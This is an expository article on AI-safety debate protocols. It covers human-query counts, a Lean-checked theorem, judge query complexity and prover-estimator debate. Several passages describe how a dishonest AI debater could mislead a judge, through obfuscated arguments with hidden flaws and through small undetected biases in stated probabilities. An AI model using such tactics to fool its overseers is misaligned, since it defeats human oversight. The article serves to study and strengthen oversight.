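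The second change is a smaller D. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose D = 150K, which limits the loss from the replacement oracle to 1/150 and gives the round bounds 3/5 and 2/5. With D = 20K the loss is 1/20. An honest Alice then wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/20) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.592, still above one half, and a dishonest one with probability at most 1/3 + 1/20 + 1/25 + 1/50 ≈ 0.443, still below it. For K = 1 the number of human queries falls to 32 × 400 × 4.605, or about 59,000.

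| Instructions | K | Human queries, as printed | With Hoeffding and D = 20K | Answers needed without a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person | 1 | 19.9 million | 59,000 | 1 |
| Large majority vote, two thirds in favour | 6 | 716 million | 2.1 million | One per vote |
| 500 near-certain judgments, all "yes" | 500 | 5.0 trillion | 14.7 billion | 500 |

The smaller bound comes with a narrower gap between the two winning probabilities, so a developer who wants a reliable verdict has to repeat the debate more often. But the larger tolerance makes the debaters' job easier. At K = 1, the judge now accepts a stated probability if the share of "yes" answers is within 1.25 percentage points of it, instead of 0.17.

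Better predictions by the AI systems would reduce the number further. The permitted error of 1/D has to cover mistakes by Alice and Bob as well as the sampling error in the human answers. If both debaters could predict the share of "yes" answers perfectly, Bob would abort only when Alice was off by at least 1/D, and the judge could accept any number within 1/(2D) of the observed share. The sampling error could then be as large as 1/(2D), four times the error the printed protocol allows, so the judge would need one sixteenth as many answers. With D = 20, that is 2 × 400 × 4.605, or about 3,700 answers. An honest Alice would win about 65 percent of the time, and a dishonest one less than 40 percent.

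The opposite case is probably more realistic. In the printed protocol with K = 1, an honest debater's estimates have to be within about 0.08 percentage points of real human opinion. On a task of a million steps, a debater who estimates by sampling makes about 80 million predictions for each human question, or about 40 billion if the task has 500 human questions. A model that can state a well-calibrated probability directly doesn't need to sample, but its estimates still have to be just as accurate.

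Improving the constants does not remove the factor K². A poll's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people asked, so halving the error requires asking four times as many people. A judge who needs to detect differences of 1/D in a divided population therefore needs a number of answers proportional to D².

Another drawback of the tolerance is that a debater can bias its probabilities slightly without affecting who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) find this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, which restates the protocol with the same constants.

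### The computer-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The constants in the checked proof differ from the printed ones, and the paper advises readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The count of 19.9 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed, and the theorem itself does not require that number.

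Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, introduced the code to the Lean community and called the theorem fairly simple. In the code, Alice states a probability and Bob accepts or rejects it. If Bob rejects it, a verifier named Vera decides. An outside source of randomness replaces the joint draw, which is a reasonable simplification because a developer who runs both debaters can also supply random numbers. The code also tracks each player's queries separately, so the human answers Vera requests aren't mixed with the debaters' predictions.

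The documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, describes two other differences. The Lean version counts only oracle queries as time, which makes no difference to a count of human queries. It also uses a weaker condition on K, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The paper requires one value of K to hold for every input that the instructions might receive, while the Lean version considers only the input under debate. A contract with clear clauses can then have a low K even if the same instructions would be very sensitive on a badly written one.

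A reader of the announcement asked what "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" meant. Irving replied that both are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. Honest Bob's 3/5 chance of winning is equivalent to the paper's 2/5 limit on a dishonest Alice's chance of winning.

### Instructions that tolerate small changes

Changing the instructions may be the most effective way to reduce the number of human answers, because the definition of K is stricter than the proof requires. The proof uses K only to ensure that the final probability changes by at most 1/150 when every answer probability changes by less than 1/D. The definition covers all other oracles, including ones that are very far from real human opinion.

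For a majority vote, for example, K is about 6 because the result reverses if support falls from two thirds to below one half. But the replacement oracle in the proof never moves support that far. With 1,001 votes, if support fell by 10 percentage points from two thirds to 56.7 percent, the majority would still be yes more than 99.99 percent of the time. D = 10 is therefore large enough for the proof. The printed formula with D = 10 gives 192 × 100 × 4.605, or about 88,000 human queries, compared with 716 million for D = 900. Using Hoeffding's inequality with D = 10 reduces the number to about 14,700.

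The same idea applies to the 500-clause contract. Suppose 90 percent of lawyers would find each clause acceptable. If the instructions are to ask one lawyer about each clause and require 500 approvals, this good contract practically never passes, because 0.9⁵⁰⁰ is about 10⁻²³. A developer could instead write instructions to take the majority view of 101 lawyers on each clause and approve the contract if every clause has majority support. The contract would then almost always pass, even if support for every clause fell from 90 to 80 percent, so D = 10 is again enough.

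These instructions contain 101 × 500 = 50,500 human questions, but the debaters predict all the answers. If Bob aborts, people answer one question about one clause about 14,700 times, a number calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. That is less than a third of the answers a direct check would need. For a contract of 5,000 clauses, the debate would need no more human answers than before, while a direct check would need 505,000. Longer instructions require more computation from the developer, but they reduce the number of human answers because the result no longer depends on fine differences in opinion.

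The method fails for questions on which opinion is evenly divided. When support is near 50 percent, a change of one percentage point shifts the probability of a "yes" majority among 101 people by about 8 points, so taking a majority makes the task more sensitive to small changes in opinion than asking one person. If the contract has one clause like this and everything else is fine, the instructions end in "yes" about half the time, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the verdict.

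This restriction becomes more important when Alice also proposes the solution. Theorem 7.2 extends the noisy protocol to that case, as Theorem 7.1 did for exact answers. Alice first states a witness, such as a research plan with a justification for each part, and the debaters then run the noisy protocol on the instructions for checking it. If a valid witness exists, the check must end in "yes" with probability above 2/3 for at least one witness. If none exists, that probability must be below 1/3 for every witness Alice could propose. The winning probabilities are again 3/5 and 2/5, and the number of human queries is still proportional to K².

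In the caffeine example, confirming that every part of Alice's research plan is clearly correct amounts to another checklist. If a plan has ten parts and people are nearly certain about each, K is at least about 10, and the printed formula gives about 2 billion human queries. Majority votes on each part would lower that number, as they did for the contract. But the contract's clauses were fixed in advance, while a dishonest Alice can look for a plan whose weakest part divides people almost evenly. The developer therefore has to write checks that give a clear result for every plan she might propose, including ones designed to be borderline.

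## How much of the debate the judge must read

A judge has to read part of the debate as well as ask people questions. In the protocol for exact answers where Bob points to one step, the judge in the example task read up to about 21,500 bits of a million-bit transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how small this amount can be.

The task is now to compute a function f that takes an n-bit input x and returns one bit. Alice argues that f(x) = 1 and Bob that f(x) = 0. (The paper swaps their sides, which only mirrors the rules.) Both debaters see x and have unlimited computing power. The judge reads one bit at a time, from the input or the transcript, and can choose each bit based on those it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the fewest bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the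 honest debater plays well. The debate can be as long as the debaters like.

### Pointing to one gate

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function, such as AND, of two bits. Those bits come from the input or from earlier gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3 for any circuit that computes f, with logarithms to base 2. The proof adapts the cross-examination protocol of 2023:

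1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate, and the two bits that feed it. Bob wins if the value does not follow from the two bits, or if he has named the output gate and Alice's value for it is 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f(x) = 1, an honest Alice evaluates the circuit correctly and Bob has no error to point out. If f(x) = 0, either Alice has recorded a 0 at the output, or the value she lists for some gate does not follow from that gate's inputs, and Bob names the gate.

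Bob needs 20 bits to name one gate in a circuit of a million gates, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Suppose gate 612,407 computes the AND of gates 201,118 and 540,002. Alice has recorded 1 and 0 for those two, but 1 for gate 612,407, which should be 0. Bob writes 612,407 in binary. The judge reads his 20 bits, looks up the wiring, reads Alice's three values and declares Bob the winner after reading 23 bits in total. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so the judge would read 43 bits for a circuit of a trillion gates.

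The judge reads less than in the 2023 protocol because the wiring does not depend on the input and the judge knows it in advance. Bob therefore no longer has to list the earlier positions that the disputed step depends on.

### Walking down the circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a second upper bound, which is that DQC(f) is at most the depth of the circuit + 1. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the output. They adapt a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, who used it to relate circuit depth to the number of bits that two parties must exchange.

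The debaters start at the output gate and walk down towards the input. Alice chooses which input to follow at an OR gate, because an OR gate has value 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1. Bob chooses at an AND gate, because an AND gate has value 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0. If f(x) = 1, Alice can keep the walk on gates with value 1 all the way down, and if f(x) = 0, Bob can keep it on gates with value 0. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, and then the input bit at the end, which decides the debate.

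For a balanced circuit with 20 levels and about a million gates, this takes 21 bits, compared with 23 for pointing to a gate. If the million gates form a single chain, each feeding the next, this takes a million and one bits, while pointing to a gate still takes 23.

The theorem is stated for every kind of gate, but the proof covers only AND and OR. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so neither input alone determines its output. Building each XOR out of AND and OR gates can double the depth. The size bound covers XOR too, because the judge can check any two-input gate against its truth table.

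### Why the judge cannot read less

A judge that reads ℓ bits chooses among many more than ℓ positions, since each bit it reads can change where it looks next. There is one possible first position, at most two second positions, at most four third positions, and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1. Suppose f depends on all n input bits, meaning that for each bit there is some input on which flipping it changes the answer. If the judge never looks at a certain input bit, whatever it has read before, flipping that bit cannot change which of two perfect debaters wins. The possible positions must therefore include all n input bits, so ℓ must be larger than log n. For a million-bit input, 19 reads cover at most 524,287 positions, so the judge needs at least 20.

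Randomness barely reduces how much the judge must read. A judge that picks positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. To prove this bound, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take, for each position i, two inputs that differ only at i and have different answers. Bob plays honestly for the input whose answer is 0, and Alice plays honestly for the input whose answer is 1. The resulting transcript fits both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading bit i.

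A judge that makes no random choices and reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions. On at least 7/8 of the pairs, it therefore gives the same verdict for both inputs and is wrong about one of them, so its error rate is at least 7/16. A randomised judge is a random choice among such judges, so its average error over these inputs is also at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

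Brown-Cohen and colleagues also convert randomised judges into deterministic ones. If a randomised judge reads q bits, a deterministic judge can replace it by reading fewer than q + log(N) + 10 bits, where N is the combined length of the input and the transcript.

### Exactly PSPACE/poly

By the paper's main theorem, a function has a DQC of O(log n), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, exactly when it is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE with "advice", a string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. Advice is needed because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each input length, even if no single program can produce them all.

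The proof that every function in PSPACE/poly has a low DQC starts from the debate of Irving and colleagues, whose judge runs in polynomial time and so can be written as a circuit of some polynomial size nᵃ. After the debate, Alice also writes out the value of every gate in this circuit, and Bob points to a wrong one. A new judge checks only that gate, which requires reading a·log n + 3 bits. For example, if the original judge's circuit in the debate about primes below 2²⁰⁰ has a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits. Repeating this step on the new judge doesn't reduce the number of bits further, because a judge that reads ℓ bits can need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates.

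For the converse, suppose the judge reads a·log n bits. It can then reach fewer than nᵃ positions, and the debaters can skip every round in which the judge would read neither message. The honest debater assumes that the opponent said 0 in each skipped round. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table that lists where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits. By the 2018 theorem, a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge stays within PSPACE, and the advice makes this PSPACE/poly.

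### Constant or logarithmic?

The 2023 protocol for exact answers needs to ask people only one question, however long the task is. Its judge still reads an amount that grows with the logarithm of the task's length, because Bob has to name the disputed step. This is consistent with the 2026 theorem that log n queries are unavoidable, since that theorem counts the bits the judge reads.

Adding human questions to the circuit shows both counts at once. Suppose some gates are questions to a person, each 1,024 bits long as in the earlier example task. The value of each of these gates is the person's "yes" or "no" answer, which we assume is exact.

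| Circuit size | Disputed gate | Bob's pointer | Other bits read | Total bits read | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million | Ordinary | 20 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| A million | Human question | 20 | 1,025 | 1,045 | 1 |
| A trillion | Ordinary | 40 | 3 | 43 | 0 |
| A trillion | Human question | 40 | 1,025 | 1,065 | 1 |

Only the pointer grows with the size of the task, and software can follow it without human help. The 2026 paper's model has only ordinary gates and no human queries.

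### The link to circuit size, and a record that has fallen

The size bound implies that a function with DQC(f) = ℓ has no circuit with fewer than 2^(ℓ−3) gates. Proving that a function in NP has a DQC of at least log n + 6 would therefore show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. Almost all functions need exponentially large circuits, but as of February 2026 the best proved lower bounds for specific functions in NP were small multiples of n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a record of about 5n and conclude that a DQC bound of log n + 6 would be a breakthrough.

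The 5n record was for circuits without XOR gates. For circuits with arbitrary two-input gates, the record was 3.1n, according to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026). The judge can check XOR gates too, so 3.1n is the better comparison. A DQC lower bound of log n + 5 would have implied a circuit lower bound of 4n, enough to beat the 3.1n record at the time.

Both records have since been broken. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reported in October that Mishra and Santhanam had raised 3.1n to 3.5n. By early November they had reached 4n minus a logarithmic term, according to *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026). That month, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reported that no superlinear bound, one that outgrows every fixed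 multiple of n, was known for any function in NP. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives superlinear bounds, but for a problem in E^NP, a far larger class.

On 24 November OpenAI posted a paper on matrix multiplication that contains the missing bound. The bound is for element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked translation of the result to ordinary circuits. For a list of 2ʷ words of 2w bits each, n bits in total, a circuit of two-input gates needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where η is a fixed positive number that the proof does not determine.

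For long enough lists, this is more than any fixed multiple of n, so a DQC bound of log n plus a constant, such as log n + 6, would no longer set a record. To do so, the excess over log n would have to grow at least as fast as η log log n. A bound of log n plus a constant could still improve what is known about particular functions. For a binary encoding of the logic problem 3-SAT, Yianni and Allahyar prove a bound of about 2.43n, which a DQC bound of log n + 6 would more than triple.

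The new circuit bound does not imply a matching bound on how much the judge must read, because a function can need a large circuit even if the judge can decide a debate about it by reading little. Element distinctness is itself an example. Suppose Alice claims that the list contains a repeat and names the two places. Bob names a bit position where he says the two words differ, and the judge then has to compare two input bits.

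Finding those bits takes repeated two-way choices, each using three gates. With 32,768 words of 30 bits (w = 15, n = 983,040), selecting the named bit from every word takes 32,768 × 29 × 3 ≈ 2.85 million gates. Selecting the two named words takes about 0.2 million more, and the comparisons add a negligible number. Alice writes out the values of these 3.05 million gates, and Bob points to an error. His pointer takes 22 bits, so the judge reads 25 bits, which is less than log n + 6 ≈ 25.9. The same construction stays below log n + 6 for longer lists, although the circuits for deciding the question without a debate grow faster than any multiple of n.

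Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether every efficiently computable function has such a low DQC.

### Twenty bits for a million-bit input

For inputs of n = 1 million bits, the paper concludes that "verification requires only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This goes further than its theorems, because 20 is only the lower bound for a function that depends on every input bit. Under the paper's protocol, the number of bits the judge must read grows with the size of the circuit, from 23 for n gates to 43 for n² and 63 for n³. The O(log n) in the main theorem omits the multiplier that accounts for this growth.

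Without a limit on complexity, the claim fails for almost all functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits. A judge that reads ℓ bits follows a decision tree with fewer than 2^ℓ branching points, and counting the possible trees shows that such judges can decide at most about 2^((ℓ+3)·2^ℓ) functions. At n = 1,000,000, even judges that read 999,980 bits can decide only a vanishing share of all functions. Almost none of those functions has a short description, so nobody would set them as tasks. For realistic tasks, the judge should need to read only dozens of bits.

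Some of these results depend less than others on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the protocol where a debater points to one gate, honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit, so the bound of log(size) + 3 holds for any debaters with enough time to do that. Alice also has to write out every gate value, which for a circuit of n² gates means a trillion bits. The PSPACE/poly theorem depends on the assumption much more. In the debate about primes below 2²⁰⁰, the judge reads 33 bits, but an honest Bob still needs around 10³⁰ steps to find out which count is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, and also ask whether debates between real language models show logarithmic scaling.

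Another of their open problems is how human value judgments would change the count. For exact answers, the table above suggests the answer is one human query plus the bits of the question. For noisy answers, the 2023 protocol as printed has the judge make about 19.9 million human queries even when K = 1, so the bits read for Bob's pointer are negligible by comparison.

Compressing the judge's work also requires Alice to have the judge's circuit, so that she can write out the computation gate by gate. Nobody has such a circuit for a person's opinion. If the judge is a language model, its developer could in principle write out the circuit, but a debate about its gates would establish only that the model gives a certain verdict, which running the model once would show with less computation.

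## Prover-estimator debate: one question and a small reward

Recursive debate splits a claim into sub-claims and expands only the disputed one, repeating this until a person can judge what is left, so nobody has to write out the whole of a long argument. It fails when Bob knows that some sub-claim is false but cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A flaw that neither side can find

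Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, about 89.7 here. She therefore splits the possible factors into three ranges, 2 to 31, 32 to 60 and 61 to 89, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob tries the possible factors, finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and disputes the third range.

Bob cannot do this for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that the number is composite, but it doesn't reveal a factor, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ candidates up to the square root. With almost no computation, Alice can split them into ten ranges and claim that each is free of factors. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob can only guess, so his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in ten after the first split,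 one in a hundred after the second, and about one in 10³⁰⁸ by the time a single candidate is left.

A judge can't reject all arguments of this kind, because an honest debater may have to make one too. If the honest side presents a proof that the primality test works, the dishonest side can reply that some step must be wrong, though it can't say which. In both debates, the judge hears a long argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says is probably flawed. Every step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument, and almost every step is correct in the dishonest one.

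Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell these two cases apart, since errors in a proof about primality are much easier to find than factors. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. The honest arguments did not look much more robust. Two of them already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to rule for the honest side.

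*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a fix in which Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she claims that a range has no factor when it does, he can prove her wrong. But this requires Bob to produce solved problems that look just like the ones in the debate. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

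### The rules

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a protocol in which Bob, whom they call the estimator, only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, is rewarded for showing that his probabilities are wrong.

The debate opens with Alice answering the question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes, and a computer draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Then come d rounds, one for each level of splitting:

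1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Each may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
3. The computer draws an answer to every sub-claim from Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines them into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
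4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result minus p. If she said "too high", she earns p minus the result. Both are multiplied by a weight for the round, and Bob loses whatever she earns.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.

After the last split, a person judges the one remaining claim, and that judgment replaces the drawn result. As in cross-examination, a fresh copy of Alice supplies the piece of the argument that the person judges. Software handles everything else, so the debate takes one human query.

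The draws test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gives a claim 95 percent but his probabilities for the sub-claims make it true in only 60 percent of draws, Alice can say "too high" and earn 0.35 times the round's weight on average.

Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime, neither debater has any idea where the factor is, and a person can check what remains after three splits into ten ranges. Bob gives her claim 0 percent. He says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor and that each is equally likely, so each "no factor here" gets 90 percent. Every draw contains exactly one false sub-claim, which is consistent with the 0 percent he gave her claim. At the second split, he spreads the remaining 10 percent doubt evenly over the next ten ranges, which gives each sub-claim 99 percent. The third split gives 99.9 percent to the claim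 that the person checks.

If Alice bets that 99.9 percent is too low, she earns 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other one, so she averages zero, as she would if she bet the other way. She gets no opening reward because Bob's estimate of 0 percent never produces a "yes". Lying therefore earns her nothing on average, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

### Stability, and why the rewards grow

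Bob can deny a true claim and spread his error over many sub-claims, so that no single probability looks very wrong. To protect an honest Alice from this, the protocol gives later rounds larger weights, so that Bob loses more from a small error late in the debate than he gained from a large error at the start. How fast the weights must grow depends on the argument's stability, ρ. If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most δ, his probability for the claim they support can be off by at most ρδ.

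Suppose a claim holds if more than half of twelve published papers support it, and eight do. To overturn it, Bob has to deny at least two of the eight, which leaves a tie. If every draw denies two of the eight at random, each paper is denied a quarter of the time and the vote always fails. An error of 1/4 in each sub-claim then produces an error of 1 in the claim, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4, because if each paper is denied with probability at most δ, the average number denied is at most 8δ, so two or more can be denied in at most 4δ of the draws. Li and colleagues give the same value of 4 for any vote with two thirds in favour.

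The general formula for such votes is the number of supporting sub-claims divided by the number Bob has to deny:

| Rule | Papers in support | Papers Bob must deny | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Majority of 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Majority of 12 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| All 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

(The constant K for a two-thirds vote was about 6 because it measured a drop in support spread over all the voters. Here, only the supporting papers can be wrongly denied.)

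In the revised protocol, the opening reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1), the first round has weight 1/ρᵈ, each later round has ρ times the weight of the one before, and the human answer has weight 1. For example, let ρ = 4 and d = 2, and suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 20 percent, an error of 0.8. This reduces Alice's opening reward by 0.8/64 = 0.0125. For his sub-claim probabilities to agree with the 20 percent, at least one must be off by 0.8/4 = 0.2, and Alice continues with that sub-claim. If he stays consistent for another round, he must make an error of at least 0.2/4 = 0.05.

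| Where Bob returns to the truth | Error Alice can expose | Weight | Cost to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims of round 1 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Sub-claims of round 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Never, until the person answers | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob loses at least 0.05 to avoid a loss of 0.0125. The general proof adds up the gains and losses over all rounds in the same way, and shows that an initial error e leaves Bob worse off by at least e(1/ρᵈ − 1/ρ^(d+1)) overall. He therefore does best by being honest, and Alice then receives the full opening reward.

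The weights don't protect Alice if the argument is more fragile than the weights were set for. Suppose the number in the earlier example is prime, Alice says so, and Bob again answers 0, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. The person confirms that the last range has no factor, and Alice earns 0.001. With weights set for ρ = 4 and three levels, she would have earned 1/4⁴, or about 0.0039, if Bob had been honest, so Bob loses less by lying. A claim that needs all ten ranges to be clear has ρ = 10. Weights set for that value would deter Bob from lying, but they would also reduce Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000.

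Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, Alice may get no reward for honesty, but she still gains nothing from dishonesty. In the discussion below their post, Barnes replied that the protocol does not solve the examples from her original work. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising honest arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by disregarding every argument that might be obfuscated. The prime-number case supports her view, because Bob's probabilities are the same whether the number is prime or composite, and the protocol can reward the honest argument only by making the reward very small.

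### The correction of July 2026

The rules above use the definition of stability from July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original. The 2025 version required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank on the way from the sub-claims to the claim. It also covered only cases in which Bob's estimate for each sub-claim was nearly right after every possible set of earlier answers. The corrected definition measures errors by the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows Bob to make his errors occur together.

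For example, suppose all twelve papers support the claim, but Bob gives a 1 percent chance that all are wrong and a 99 percent chance that all are right. His probability for each paper is off by only one percentage point, and that is the largest error Alice can expose by continuing with a single paper. But once the first paper comes out wrong, Bob's estimates for the other eleven are completely wrong, so the old definition did not cover this case. The majority fails 1 percent of the time, as often as each paper does, so the error hasn't shrunk. If Bob instead denies a random six papers in 2 percent of the draws, the majority fails twice as often, although his probability for each paper is still off by only one point. Under the corrected definition, ρ cannot be below 1 for any claim that Bob could overturn by denying its sub-claims.

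Barnes had objected that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but if a claim needs all q of its sub-claims, ρ equals q and ρᵈ is the size of the whole argument.

The correction also undermines a remedy that Brown-Cohen and Irving had borrowed from von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The remedy was to back each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Suppose a claim has ten necessary conditions, each backed by a vote on twelve favourable pieces of evidence. Bob can deny six random pieces behind one condition in a fraction 2δ of the draws, and do the same to each other condition in different draws. Each piece's probability is then off by δ, but the claim fails in a fraction 20δ of the draws.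 So ρ is 20, compared with 10 without the votes. Voting helped under the old definition because six pieces of evidence were very unlikely to all fail at once.

### What the theorem guarantees

With the corrected definition, Theorem 6.1 has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice. It assumes that the argument can be split with stability ρ at every level, and that she knows the right answer to every sub-claim. Her expected payoff on such a question is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how much computing power Bob has. The second part covers any strategy Alice might use. For each one there is a reply by Bob, of limited size, that holds her average payoff to at most

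(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. This part requires neither stability nor that anybody knows the answers to the sub-claims.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice expects a reward of at least 1/4,096, or about 0.000244. If she answers one question in ten wrongly, a good enough Bob keeps her expected reward at or below 0.000220 + η. For the theorem to guarantee that she gains by correcting those answers, η must be smaller than the difference between 0.000244 and 0.000220, which is only 0.000024.

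The proof of the second part generalises what Bob did with the ten ranges. He said that one of them contained the factor and that each was equally likely. The factor was in one particular range, but Alice could not tell his draws from the true answers. To construct such probabilities for any Alice, the proof starts with a Bob who treats all 2^q combinations of answers as equally likely. The next step is to find a test that separates his draws from the true answers by more than a small amount δ, averaged over all questions. The tests are small procedures that may use Alice's own strategy, including her rule for choosing a sub-claim. Whenever a test succeeds, Bob's probabilities are shifted a little to weaken it. A standard result on gradient descent, a method of improving a solution by small steps, limits how many shifts are needed before every test fails. Alice can then gain at most 2δ per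 round on average from Bob's errors.

Nobody could run this procedure, because each shift compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists and limits his size, and training has to find him in some other way. The limit is also large. The proof gives at most some multiple of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

steps, where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor comes from keeping a probability for every combination of answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require q to stay fixed as tasks grow. For twelve sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. For a vote over 99 papers, it is about 10⁸⁹.

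Since η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), the factor 1/η² grows with depth at least as fast as ρ^(2d). The full argument has qᵈ claims at the bottom, so for fixed q the bound guarantees a saving over writing everything out only if ρ² is less than q. The twelve-paper vote with ρ = 4 doesn't meet this condition, because 16 is more than 12. A wider vote can meet it, but makes the factor 2^(3q) very large. The bound is an upper limit, and a language model that states sensible probabilities might need far less, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

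The theorem also depends on Bob having access to what Alice knows. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob are meant to be the same model or similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob cannot defend against.

### Honest on average, if Alice moves first

Bob's reply is only guaranteed to work on average over a given collection of questions. On a single question, his probabilities may be very inaccurate, and Alice may do better by being dishonest. Her payoff is therefore a training signal that favours correct answers over many debates, whereas the judge's decision in the 2023 protocols is a verdict on the question being debated.

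Bob's best reply also depends on Alice's strategy, and a reply that works against one strategy may fail against another. Theorem 6.2 therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply to it. If both conditions of the first part hold for nearly all questions and both debaters play almost optimally, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. But "almost optimally" is a strict requirement. To show that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions, the proof requires each debater's payoff to be less than ε/ρ^(d+1) below the best achievable. For ε = 1 percent, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 0.0000024, in a game where the human answer alone can change the payoff by almost 1. A later protocol by Li and colleagues for the same class of problems gives guarantees for each question and doesn't need this kind of equilibrium.

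Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that training approaches the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026) followed this advice in *When Debate Fails*, which they present as the first attempt to train language models on the protocol, and updated Bob five times for each update to Alice. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger language models stood in for the human. After up to 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy was still around 60 percent, with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better.

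Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, though they do not think it refutes the theory. Their experiment is too limited to show that the failure is structural. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and in a sample transcript Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. None of the debates was designed to contain a hidden flaw. Bob was also trained on the correct answers to individual sub-claims, which takes more than the one judgment per debate that the protocol calls for. The results do show that an incentive present at equilibrium can be too weak and noisy for ordinary training to pick up, even when the judge supplies those extra answers.

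The protocol itself makes the incentive weak. However large the argument, a debate costs one human query, but the reward gap between an Alice who is always right and one who is always wrong is only about 1/ρ^(d+1), minus η. For claims split into twelve sub-claims at every level:

| Levels d | Claims at the bottom | Gap at ρ = 2 | Gap at ρ = 4 | Gap at ρ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/144 |
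| 3 | 1,728 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/20,736 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 1 in 3.0 million |
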